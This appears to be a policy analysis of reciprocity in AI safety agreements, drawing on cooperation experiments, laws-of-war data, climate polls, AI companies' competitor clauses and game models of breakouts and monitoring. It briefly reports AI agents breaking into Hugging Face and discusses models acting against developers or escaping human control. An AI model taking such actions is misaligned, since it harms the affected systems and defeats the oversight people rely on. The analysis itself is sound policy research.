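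Some people respond to others' behavior even when they will not interact with them again. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a public goods game, in which each member of a group can keep money or put it into a shared fund. In a typical version, four people have 20 tokens each, and every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each one put in, but the group as a whole gains 0.6. Groups in the study played only once, so nobody could reward or punish anyone later. Fischbacher and colleagues asked each participant how much they would contribute at different levels of contribution by the others.

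Half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About a third were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. The conditional cooperators seem to have preferred contributing when others did and disliked being the only one to contribute. They cannot have been trying to deter anyone, because the game had no second round.

With those proportions, a random pair has a 44% chance of containing no free rider, and a random group of four has a 20% chance. Conditional cooperators can sustain a high level of giving among themselves, but they give less when the group includes a free rider. The same odds would apply to a safety agreement among four AI developers if companies resembled the people in the experiment, although a company's choices depend on its owners and its market as well as its managers' characters.

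*Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) describes many people as willing to cooperate if they believe that others will too. A false report of a lapse could therefore make these people stop cooperating, though the experiments with built-in errors suggest that they would be more patient if they knew that mistakes happen.

### Retaliation in wartime

No higher authority enforces the laws of war while the fighting lasts, so much depends on how the enemy responds to a violation. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow concluded that states enforce these laws partly through reciprocity, and that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty.

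*The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a later book manuscript by Morrow (2009), gives a fuller account of the evidence. It covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow and his assistants judged how each side had treated the other in nine areas, including prisoners, civilians, chemical weapons and conduct at sea. They rated compliance on four levels, based on the severity and frequency of violations. Full compliance meant no reported violations, high compliance meant minor or infrequent ones, low compliance meant frequent major ones, and noncompliance meant major violations on such a scale that the rule hardly mattered.

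The percentages below come from Morrow's counts. Each row shows how sides behaved when their enemy was at a given level. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Enemy's conduct | Cases | Full compliance | High | Low | Noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 391 | 69% | 27% | 4% | 1% |
| High | 421 | 25% | 52% | 18% | 5% |
| Low | 194 | 7% | 39% | 41% | 12% |
| Noncompliance | 60 | 3% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

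Enemies tended to behave alike, and in more than 90% of cases they were at most one level of compliance apart. Full compliance fell most between sides whose enemy had a clean record and sides whose enemy had a few violations. But when an enemy ignored a rule, only a fifth of sides ignored it just as thoroughly. Morrow concludes that this is "not a tit-for-tat process", because the responses rarely matched the violations that provoked them.

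Two enemies might also behave alike because they are fighting the same brutal war. Morrow's statistical analysis controlled for the intensity of the fighting, the balance of power and the type of government, and tried to separate each side's influence on the other. Reciprocity was still one of the strongest influences on conduct.

Replies were also fast. Once one side had broken a rule, the estimated chance that the other would break it the next day was over 40%, and within five days it was about five in six. These estimates use the date of each side's first violation, so some of the second violations may have been unrelated to the first. If most of them were replies, governments had little time to find out whether the first violation was deliberate or had happened at all.

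### Where reciprocity worked and where it failed

Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes the difference to who can break the rule. A soldier cannot use poison gas unless commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can kill a civilian or a prisoner against orders. The enemy then has trouble telling whether the government meant to comply, and feuds can start by accident, as they do between tit-for-tat players when moves go wrong.

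AI commitments probably differ in the same way. A very large training run needs money, chips and a decision by senior managers, so a breach of a cap on training is unlikely to be one engineer's mistake. A promise to monitor every internal use of a model is closer to the rules on prisoners, because many employees could break it without permission. An AI agent could also be responsible for a breach, as with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. By this reasoning, replying in kind should work better for the cap than for the monitoring promise.

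Governments responded to violations by individuals at least as strongly as to violations that the enemy's leaders had ordered, even though the ordered ones were worse on average. Morrow suggests that retaliation may push a government to discipline its own soldiers but is less likely to change a policy the government has already chosen. Washington could use the same logic to hold Beijing responsible for a Chinese company's lapse, but this would make sense only if Beijing could control the company and knew what it had done.

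Ratification made little difference to overall conduct. Sides complied fully in 42% of cases when both had ratified the latest treaty and in 39% when they had not. But joint ratification made reciprocity 28% to 162% stronger, depending on the comparison. On matters that individual soldiers could not easily affect, both sides complied fully in 57% of pairs when both had ratified, compared with 37% when neither had. A shared treaty seems to deter some first violations. It can also make the response harsher if deterrence fails, a point that Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War* draws from Morrow's 2014 book.

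Pairs in which only one side had ratified had the worst combined record. Morrow takes this as a sign that one-sided restraint is unwise. The inference is shaky because there were only 106 such pairs, and because a government that refused to sign may already have planned to break the rules, in which case its enemy's restraint did not cause the violations. Democracies that had ratified behaved better than those that had not, even when the enemy had not ratified. For other governments, ratifying made little difference unless both sides had done so.

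Some violations brought no reply. North Korea lacked the means to retaliate for the bombing of its cities during the Korean War, and Ethiopia had too few aircraft to retaliate for Italy's bombing in the 1930s. In rare cases, a side could have retaliated and chose not to. United Nations forces in Korea continued to treat enemy wounded humanely although North Korea and China did not do the same for UN wounded. This restraint is the closest wartime parallel to a developer that keeps a safeguard because of the people it protects.

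First violations usually came early in a war, if they came at all. Morrow argues that a government has no reason to wait if it sees an advantage in breaking a rule. He examined the serious early violations that his statistical model failed to predict and judged that at least eleven favored the violator even if the enemy retaliated. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan shortly after Pearl Harbor, although its own supply ships in the Pacific were vulnerable. Japan did not use its submarines against Allied merchant shipping, and the United States gained a large advantage. Fear of retaliation is a weak deterrent when one side expects to gain more from a contest without rules.

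These findings rest on incomplete records, because governments hide atrocities and invent accusations against their enemies. For many cases, Morrow's team had no direct evidence and assumed a standard level of conduct. The table leaves out cases where they did this for both sides. The wartime record may also exaggerate how readily governments at peace would drop a shared safeguard. Enemies who are already fighting have given up trade, diplomacy and most other forms of pressure, so they have fewer alternatives to retaliating in kind than the United States and China do in their competition over AI. The record does show that governments with professional staffs and a great deal at stake copy each other's lapses, which student experiments could not.

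Morrow looked for signs that governments answered a violation in one area with a violation in another, such as mistreating prisoners because the enemy had bombed civilians, but found no regular pattern. Enemies could abandon one restraint and keep others, so a dispute over one AI commitment need not end all the others.

### Whether voters want to reply in kind

A democratic government's threat is easier to believe if its voters would support carrying it out. Chilton's survey experiment *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found qualified support for the theory that democracies may follow the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same. By contrast, Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analyzed two sets of surveys covering 26 countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting emissions only if others did.

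A 2009 survey in the United States and 12 European countries asked whether respondents' own side should do as much as it could against climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79% chose the first answer, ranging from 61% in Turkey to 92% in Portugal, with 76% in the United States.

The second, a World Bank poll in 16 countries, asked people what their country should do if others reached a climate agreement and what it should do if they did not. The combined answers divide people into four groups:

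| | Act either way | Act in neither case | Act only if others do | Act only if others do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 countries | 86% | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| United States | 73% | 13% | 12% | 3% |
| China | 96% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The last group wanted their country to make up for others' inaction, which is the opposite of reciprocating. This group was small everywhere, as was the group that wanted to copy other countries. Most people's stated views did not depend on what other countries did.

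People can tell a pollster that their country should do its best without giving anything up. The 2009 question did not mention a price, and some of the 79% might have answered differently if it had mentioned higher fuel bills and listed the countries that were not paying them. In 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found that people valued broad international participation in climate agreements, which is compatible with wanting their own country to act in any case.

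The climate results probably apply better to some AI commitments than to others. A country that cuts emissions alone bears more than its share of the burden, but it does not give a rival a decisive military or economic lead. Testing models for dangerous abilities is similar, since it protects the public whatever other countries do. A pause in training is different if voters believe that a foreign rival could use the time to get ahead. The AI employees who petitioned for a slowdown in 2026, who know the drawbacks of one better than most poll respondents, did not think any laboratory could manage it alone.

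Conditional promises may also fail to persuade the people they are meant to influence. For *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Michaël Aklin, Mark Buntaine and Matto Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries to test whether one government's climate pledge raised support for ambitious policies abroad. Only unconditional pledges raised support. When a company or government offers to slow its AI work if others do the same, it makes the kind of pledge that had no such effect in the experiments. However, rival executives are a different audience from foreign voters and might find a conditional offer easier to accept.

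Tingley and Tomz found that many people were willing to impose economic sanctions on polluters or shame them in international forums. Support for these penalties was much higher than for polluting more in response, and it was stronger when the polluter had violated a treaty. Polluting more would harm bystanders, just as dropping an AI safeguard can. If voters think about AI as they did about climate, a democratic government could more credibly threaten trade penalties than threaten to make its own models less safe. But most AI promises are company policies or loosely worded understandings, so a government that wanted to punish a lapse would often have no treaty violation to point to.

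## Lowering safeguards because a rival has lower ones

Several AI companies' safety policies contain competitor clauses, which let the company weaken a safeguard if another developer has a similar model with weaker protection. These companies have announced in advance that they may copy a rival's unsafe move, whereas the players in the laboratory race did so without announcing it. The companies argue that once someone else's unguarded model is available, guarding their own no longer makes the world much safer, and they don't present weakening a safeguard as punishment.

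The argument depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. A developer can measure this against several baselines, such as what people can do without AI, the models available in some past year, or its own previous model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines companies that use a competitor's model as the baseline. Of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to this comparison, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

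### The clauses in company policies

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company kept the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments. The argument was defensive, since the company might need a powerful model quickly to stop someone else's.

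In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The clause no longer required an emergency, a bad actor or prior consultation, and Anthropic could use it before the rival had released anything.

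OpenAI's 2023 framework had no such clause. The company added one in April 2025, in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must also meet three conditions:

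- it judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence about other companies' models. The competitor clause's three conditions don't apply to this judgment, so a rival's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's look sufficient without any public acknowledgment.

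In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a sentence to its framework saying that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed the sentence in September but kept a passage noting that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also kept one allowing weaker security for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

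Under Meta's definition, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, two equally dangerous models could each stay below the threshold because the other exists. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft and Amazon more vaguely compare their models with other available tools, which could include a rival's model.

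The competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework may not last. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. The announcement did not mention the clause. Constantin (2026) called the change a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on September 1, when it rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

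OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the level it judges acceptable unless it adds further safeguards. The framework makes no exception based on what rivals have released.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now distinguishes between measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and measures it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

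Anthropic's plans for itself include keeping at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, known as ASL-3, such as automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out the company's commitments about competitors in an appendix. The table gives the appendix's three scenarios. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, roughly a doubling of its pace.

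| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
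| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these scenarios requires Anthropic to hold back in a close race against a careless rival, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every competitor would be careful. A single careless competitor removes the duty to delay, however many careful ones there are. Poor evidence can also remove it, because the commitments require clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

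Anthropic may still choose to hold back. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the current text it promises that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the table does not cover. This is a statement of intent, and a rival could hardly show that Anthropic had broken it.

The company may conclude that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry but go ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway. If so, it must also publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison with them affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors to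 the board. These rules would expose the decision to criticism but would not stop the company from going ahead.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that the rewritten policy reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now promises weaker safeguards that it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The old policy resembled tit-for-tat, and the new one is more like a version that starts by defecting. If both players start that way, they never cooperate, because each is waiting for the other.

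The resemblance is only partial, since Anthropic keeps some safeguards unconditionally and must use stronger ones if it has a clear lead. But if two developers in a close race both adopted this policy, neither would have to introduce the stronger safeguards, even if each were willing to do so if the other did. The new policy is better in one respect, because its appendix describes how a competitor's good conduct would raise safeguards. The 2024 clause could only lower them and set no conditions for restoring them.

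### Judging a rival's model from outside

The case for lowering a safeguard has four premises:

1. The rival's model is as capable as one's own.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. One's own safeguard therefore does little to reduce the total risk.
4. Keeping it costs business, and with that, influence over how AI develops.

Companies have trouble assessing even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards although it was unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Assuming the worst was cautious in that case, but it is dangerous with a rival's model, because a developer that overestimates the model may remove its own safeguards in response to a threat that doesn't exist. Williams and colleagues note that a developer may have to rely on the rival's public statements, which can be incomplete,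 exaggerated or based on tests that are hard to compare. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked together on evaluations.

Safeguards are even harder to observe. A company may keep them confidential for security or commercial reasons, and some, such as measures taken before release, do not show in a model's answers. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can judge whether a rival's safeguards are equivalent when they lack rigorous ways to measure their own. A developer that wants to release a model quickly also has a motive to underrate its rival's precautions.

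These doubts add up. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that a rival's model is as capable as its own. If that is true, it is 70% sure that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and if both are true, it is 70% sure that dropping its own safeguards would add little risk. The probability that all three beliefs are correct is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%. The developer would be fairly confident at each step but more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

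OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent such mistakes, and Anthropic's 2024 clause had no equivalent. But none of the frameworks Williams and colleagues examined explained how a company would make these assessments.

### How much risk a second unguarded model adds

Even if a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, a developer's own safeguards may still matter, depending on the kind of harm.

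Suppose each of two developers has a 1% chance of losing control of a model in a given year, and that these accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. One developer then drops its safeguards, and its own risk rises to 10%. The total now depends heavily on whether the other developer follows:

| Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Chance of at least one accident |
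|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 19.0% |

If the careful developer dropped its safeguards to match its rival, it would add 8.1 percentage points to the total risk. If the rival had kept its safeguards, the same decision would have added 8.9 points. The rival's carelessness has therefore reduced the value of the careful developer's safeguards by only about 9%, so for accidents like these it is wrong to argue that those safeguards no longer reduce total risk.

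The accidents might not be independent. If both models would fail because of the same flaw in a common training method, the second unguarded model would add less than this to the chance of an accident. But several escaped models could be more dangerous together. Williams and colleagues suggest they might amplify one another's harmful behavior or exchange code and strategies.

Other harms, such as bad medical advice or help with a suicide attempt, grow with the number of users. Suppose weak safeguards lead to one serious case a year for every million users, and strong ones to one for every ten million. A careful developer has 400 million users, and its careless rival has 100 million. Together they cause 140 cases a year, 40 of them from the careful developer. If the careful developer drops its safeguards too, the total rises to 500. Even if strict safeguards drove 100 million users to the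 rival, as a defender of the competitor clause might object, the total would be 230, less than half of what it would be if both companies were careless.

Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker may need only one unguarded model. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon without an unguarded model and a 10% chance with one. Once the rival releases its unguarded model, the group's chance is 10% whether or not the careful developer guards a model that could offer the same help, so the developer's safeguard no longer reduces the risk in this case.

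Williams and colleagues explain that three further conditions must hold for that to be true: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. If a fifth of such groups would use only the careful developer's better-known model, keeping its safeguards would hold the average chance of success to 8.2%, and dropping them would add 1.8 points. If access to both models also raised the other groups' chance from 10% to 12%, dropping the safeguards would add 3.4 points. That is much less than the 8.1 points in the accident example, but still a lot when the harm is a biological attack.

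The case for matching a rival's lower safeguards against misuse also depends on how long the rival's model will stay unguarded. It is strongest when the rival has published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A rival that runs the model on its own servers could add safeguards the following week, and the careful developer would then have given up its own for nothing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with openly available ones when deciding how well to secure them. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear that the code allows the same comparison for safety measures.

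Theft resembles misuse in that a foreign intelligence service that can easily steal one company's model gains less from stealing an equally capable one from another. The argument from marginal risk is therefore a fairly good defence of Google DeepMind's remaining passage on security, and of Anthropic's decision to recommend protection against government thieves without promising it. But Anthropic's appendix also covers the danger that highly capable models might act against their developers' wishes, and a careful developer's safeguards against that danger keep most of their value even if a rival's are weaker. OpenAI's clause is narrower, since it applies to one area of capability at a time and only if the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. If OpenAI applied the clause faithfully, it might sometimes lower its safeguards against biological misuse, but hardly ever those against an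 AI system that improves itself out of human control.

### What it costs to stay careful

A developer with a competitor clause can still adopt demanding safeguards on its own. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company also halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It attached no condition about competitors to any of these measures.

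Anthropic worries more about losing its position than about the immediate expense. It wrote in its current policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances. The more careful ones would then be less able to study safety or to do the public any good. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

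Every developer can use this reasoning. If each believes the world is safer with itself in the lead, each has a reason to drop safeguards to keep up, and they cannot all be right about who should lead. A joint slowdown would avoid this problem, and OpenAI endorsed "collective action among frontier labs" in October 2026 in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

Staying careful also has commercial advantages. Williams and colleagues mention a "trust premium" that attracts customers, partners and talented staff, a head start in preparing for future regulation, and a better reputation if something goes wrong. A company that removes a safeguard may find it harder to defend itself in court, because having had the safeguard is evidence that it knew about the risk.

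The brief compares this with a worker who develops mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. In doing so, they would reject the argument a developer makes when it points to a rival's unguarded model, at least where several companies contribute to one person's injury.

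### How standards fall across the industry

Competitor clauses could lower standards even if every company judged its rivals perfectly. One careless developer might suddenly set the level for everybody else. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer only partly prevents this, because how far OpenAI could fall still depends on the least protective developer. Suppose protection runs on a scale from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8. If a rival falls to 3, OpenAI may go down to just above 3, provided it judges that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. If another rival then falls to 1, OpenAI may go down to just above 1 on the same condition.

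Standards could also fall gradually. Suppose five developers each weaken a safeguard once a year, and each change adds half a percentage point to the total risk of a catastrophe. Each developer could honestly call its own contribution small, but after four years the twenty changes would have added 10 percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned about this kind of "risk creep".

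A fixed baseline makes such drift easier to notice. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second tier of biological and chemical danger if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. One of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons is similarly based on a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's new release doesn't change either baseline, so a company can't call its model harmless just because others are equally dangerous. The company could still weaken the safeguards that apply above the threshold.

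Other industries set their baselines higher. European transport regulators require new systems to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the 2026 rewrite in an interview with *TIME*. He said the company did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

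In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 safeguards, which it did at reasonable cost, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Government action had also been slow, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

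Anthropic also feared that one company could not build some of the stronger safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which described the highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible". This argument differs from the one about marginal risk because whether a safeguard can be built does not depend on what rivals do. Under the old policy, however, a company that could not build a required safeguard would have had to pause. Rivals matter to the decision to pause because they could go ahead in the meantime.

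Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment had recommended such escape clauses. But he now conceded that people could easily have gotten the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later abandon its commitments.

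Williams and Freund give another reason for the change. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. A strict promise could therefore have made the company less honest in public about the danger.

Critics saw the change mainly as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it "a matter of trust" and examined how far Anthropic had gone back on its word. The abandoned commitments he listed included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also noted that Karnofsky, who now thought specific commitments had been a mistake, had not been at Anthropic when it made them.

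Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would have the same effect. They also fear that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

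In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and later use its escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because it is more honest. But Anthropic could also have kept an unconditional promise to pause over the risk of losing control of its models, where its own safeguards matter most, and made only its promises about misuse and theft depend on competitors. It would still have risked falling behind, but over a narrower range of dangers.

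The rewrite also affects how far rivals can rely on Anthropic. Anthropic changed its policy openly, before it reached the levels at which the strictest safeguards would have applied, and it did not lower any existing safeguards, so the change was not a lapse. OpenAI would therefore have had no grounds to invoke its own competitor clause.

But a rival considering a costly pause needs to know what Anthropic will do under pressure, and it has now seen Anthropic withdraw a central promise before facing that test. Suppose the rival was 80% sure that Anthropic would keep a promise to pause under pressure. If it thinks a company that would break the promise is twice as likely to make such a revision as one that would keep it, its confidence falls to 67%, right at the trust threshold in the earlier example of a cap on training runs. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023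 and July 2026. Most of the revisions were minor and some strengthened oversight, but their number shows how easily the company can change its own rules.

How much trust the change destroyed depends on how much rivals had believed the old promise to pause. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep it, and a rival that agreed with them lost little when the promise disappeared. The new commitments are more modest but easier to check. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months and publicly grade its progress toward its safety goals, so a rival can build up a record of whether it keeps its promises. That record will be less informative than it could be, because Anthropic sets the goals, does the grading and faces outside review of its reports only in limited circumstances.

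## Detection delay and the time left to respond

A threat to reply to a lapse loses force if the reply comes late. Suppose a government secretly breaks a shared cap on training runs, and its counterpart needs k rounds to notice and respond. The cheat collects T in each of those rounds and P in every later one, if the counterpart then drops the cap for good. Cheating is worth

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k P/(1 − δ),

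and keeping the cap is worth R/(1 − δ). Permanent retaliation therefore deters cheating only if

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When k is 1, this is the earlier condition for grim trigger. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right side is 1/2. At δ = 0.9, keeping the cap is worth 30 points. Cheating is worth 28.7 points if it stays hidden for six rounds and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven, so deterrence fails once k exceeds 6.

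The table gives the largest k at which deterrence still works. The last column uses the high-temptation payoffs from Rapoport and Chammah's experiments.

| δ | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 rounds | None |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds | None |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds | None |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds | 3 rounds |

Unpredictable inspections deter cheating better than scheduled ones. If a government inspects every nine rounds, its rival can start cheating just after an inspection and come out ahead. If the government instead has a one-in-nine chance of catching the rival in each round, cheating still lasts nine rounds on average, but at δ = 0.9 the risk is just enough to deter it. This is because the rival may be caught in the first round or two, when it still has most of the value of future restraint to lose.

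### Races that someone can win

A breakout is a secret advance meant to gain a decisive lead before the other side can respond. If it succeeds, the other side has no later round in which to punish it. The response window is the time between detecting a breakout and when it is too late to respond.

The prospect of a decisive lead can also destroy restraint before either side has one. If two governments with prisoner's dilemma payoffs are both sure that the race will be over by the end of 2030, neither has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the present, as in any such game with a known last round. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this.

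Mutual restraint can also last through the final round if the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, because each government then prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to overwhelm any army, is a stag hunt. Such a race could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people in the winning country enough power to end its democracy. A government that took these dangers seriously would break an agreement only if it thought the other side was breaking it.

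Nuclear rivals had another reason for restraint. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. AI rivals may have no comparable basis for agreement if the winner of their race might gain a lasting monopoly.

Where a breakout is tempting, deterrence depends on the chance of catching it in time. Let q be that chance, and let the four payoffs now cover the whole outcome of the race. A breakout is worth (1 − q)T + qP, so restraint is at least as good when

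q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the same fraction as before, with q in place of δ^k. Under the standard payoffs, the other side must catch at least half of all breakouts in time. That threshold rises to 89% if winning outright is worth 20 instead of 5.

### A pause with a clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long an agreement could last if a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wants to test proposals such as Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040.

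The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas. It runs out of these ideas as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in Gan's example their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out later therefore has more computing power to close the same gap between the two countries' models. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it breaks out after one year of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. A leader that takes ten months to detect a breakout would be in time if the breakout began on the first day of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

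The two countries then play a game in four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings a month that it would produce if one country were cheating. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m for the monitoring.
3. Each country secretly decides whether to pause or advance.
4. If only one advances and a finding arrives in time, the other can restart its own research, which leads to an open race. Otherwise the breakout succeeds and the game ends.

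Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. It has all of the control after its own successful breakout, half of it under a pause or an open race, and none if the other breaks out. Gan calculates each payoff by multiplying what a country would have by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, then subtracting the cost of its program. In the letters used so far, the payoffs are:

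| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Value if none occurs | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: breaks out and succeeds | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| P: both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: pauses while the other breaks out | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The threat to restart is credible here because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. The agreement must also pass two tests. To deter a breakout, monitoring has to catch it in time with a probability of at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Gan counts the response window from the start of the breakout, so detection has to happen inside it. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

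m ≥ 0.383/w.

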